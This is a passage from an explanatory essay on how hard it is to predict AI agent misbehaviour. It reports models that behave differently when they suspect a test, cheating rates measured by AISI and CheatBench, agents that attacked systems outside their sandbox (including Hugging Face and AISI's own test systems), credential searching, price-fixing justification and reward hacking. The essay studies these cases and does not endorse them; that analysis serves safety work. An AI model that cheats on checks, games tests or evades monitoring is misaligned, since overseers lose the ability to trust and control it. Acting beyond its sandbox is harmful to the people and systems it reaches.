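But an agent whose results vary across runs can still act with purpose within each run. Chance may determine which idea an agent tries first, and the agent may then pursue that idea for hours. The Hugging Face attack is hard to describe as a hot mess, since hundreds of agents worked towards the same end, even if they often got in each other's way.

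Hägele and colleagues mostly used tasks with a clear right answer and scoring they believe was well designed. They expect capable models to make mostly consistent errors if training rewards the wrong thing. OpenAI's flawed training tasks did reward the wrong thing, so the study gives little reason to expect models trained on them to fail at random.

How much testing a developer needs depends on whether a failure is consistent or erratic. A few runs can reveal a consistent failure once the tester has found the right situation, but an erratic one takes many more. A single good run, like the one in which Anthropic's research model stopped its attack, may be very weak evidence of how the model will behave in other runs.

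### When a model suspects a test

All of these methods become less reliable if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. If it thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may do things it wouldn't do to real people, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. It may also behave unusually well because it thinks somebody is testing its alignment, and then it looks safer than it is.

The first problem seems to be growing in OpenAI's models. Järviniemi and colleagues found that, in AISI's 100 scenarios, GPT-5.5 stated in less than 10% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. The rate was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 89% for GPT-6 Astra.

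The second problem is that newer Claude models suspected a test much more often than Mythos 5 did. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, although it identified one 45% of the time when AISI asked it afterwards what the exercise was for. The newer models also attacked much less. From reading transcripts, Järviniemi and colleagues think that suspicion partly explains the good results of Opus 5.5, since it usually led the model not to attack.

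Tests are often easy for a model to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests, but only about 5% of those from real conversations. The clues were often as simple as an exam-style question. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones, which is a strong argument for using real material where possible.

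AI models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. *CheatBench* (2026), which measures cheating by nine AI agents, found that they cheated no less often in runs where they suspected their honesty was being tested. This doesn't show that suspicion has no effect, because agents may be most suspicious when the opportunity to cheat is unusually tempting. A better experiment would remove the suspicion from the transcript, rerun the model and see whether it cheats more. Even that could fail if the model recognises the test without writing that it has.

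### Whether more capable models cheat more

Misbehaviour would be easier to forecast if it rose or fell steadily with capability. AISI used an AI monitor to detect attempts to cheat in its security tests and found no such trend.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives some of the cheating rates from AISI's chart. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The true rates are probably higher, since the monitor may have missed some attempts. AISI concludes that cheating depends heavily on training methods, not on capability alone.

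In contrast, *CheatBench* found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less often on matched tasks than GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The older models found fewer opportunities to cheat, and they also cheated less often after finding a clue. The two results are compatible because *CheatBench* compares models further apart in age. There may be a long-term rise in cheating that is hard to see among models released within a few months of each other.

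Neither result would help much in predicting how a particular new model will behave. Mythos Preview had the lowest rate in AISI's study, yet its successor, Mythos 5, took most of the out-of-scope actions in AISI's incident. *CheatBench* also found that agents that rarely cheat on one kind of task may cheat often on another.

A stable rate of cheating can also become more dangerous as models improve, because a more capable model can do more damage with each attempt. AISI reports that it accidentally gave a model an impossible task, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. The attempt set off an alarm and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

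### Predicting the kind of failure

There is a strong case that the 2026 incidents should not have surprised anyone. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI pursuing almost any goal may try to gain resources and control because these help it succeed. By 2016, OpenAI's boat-racing agent had provided a simple example of reward hacking.

More specific evidence came later, in Anthropic's safety reports. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 called price fixing unethical and then justified doing it. Mythos Preview searched a computer's running processes for users' credentials. OpenAI also had warnings from its own systems, including a rise in cheating during training that it noticed only after the attack.

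Common misbehaviour was also easy to predict at scale. If GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6% rate in AISI's tests applied to ExploitGym, 20,000 runs would include about 2,500 attempts to cheat, enough to expect that a few might go badly wrong.

In June, someone could reasonably have forecast that an agent with an impossible task would attack something outside its sandbox. The timing and form of the attack were much harder to predict. They would have been very unlikely to forecast that about 700 agents would attack Hugging Face in July to learn how to fool a check that OpenAI wasn't using.

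For many safety decisions, knowing the kind of failure is enough. A tester can close an internet connection, check that tasks are solvable and monitor runs without knowing which agent will misbehave, so the limits on prediction are a poor reason to leave out these precautions.

The limits on predicting what a deep-learning system will do help excuse misjudging a particular model. When Anthropic chose between two versions of Mythos 5, no existing method could have reliably predicted how much more often one would do serious harm than the other in situations the company had not yet imagined.
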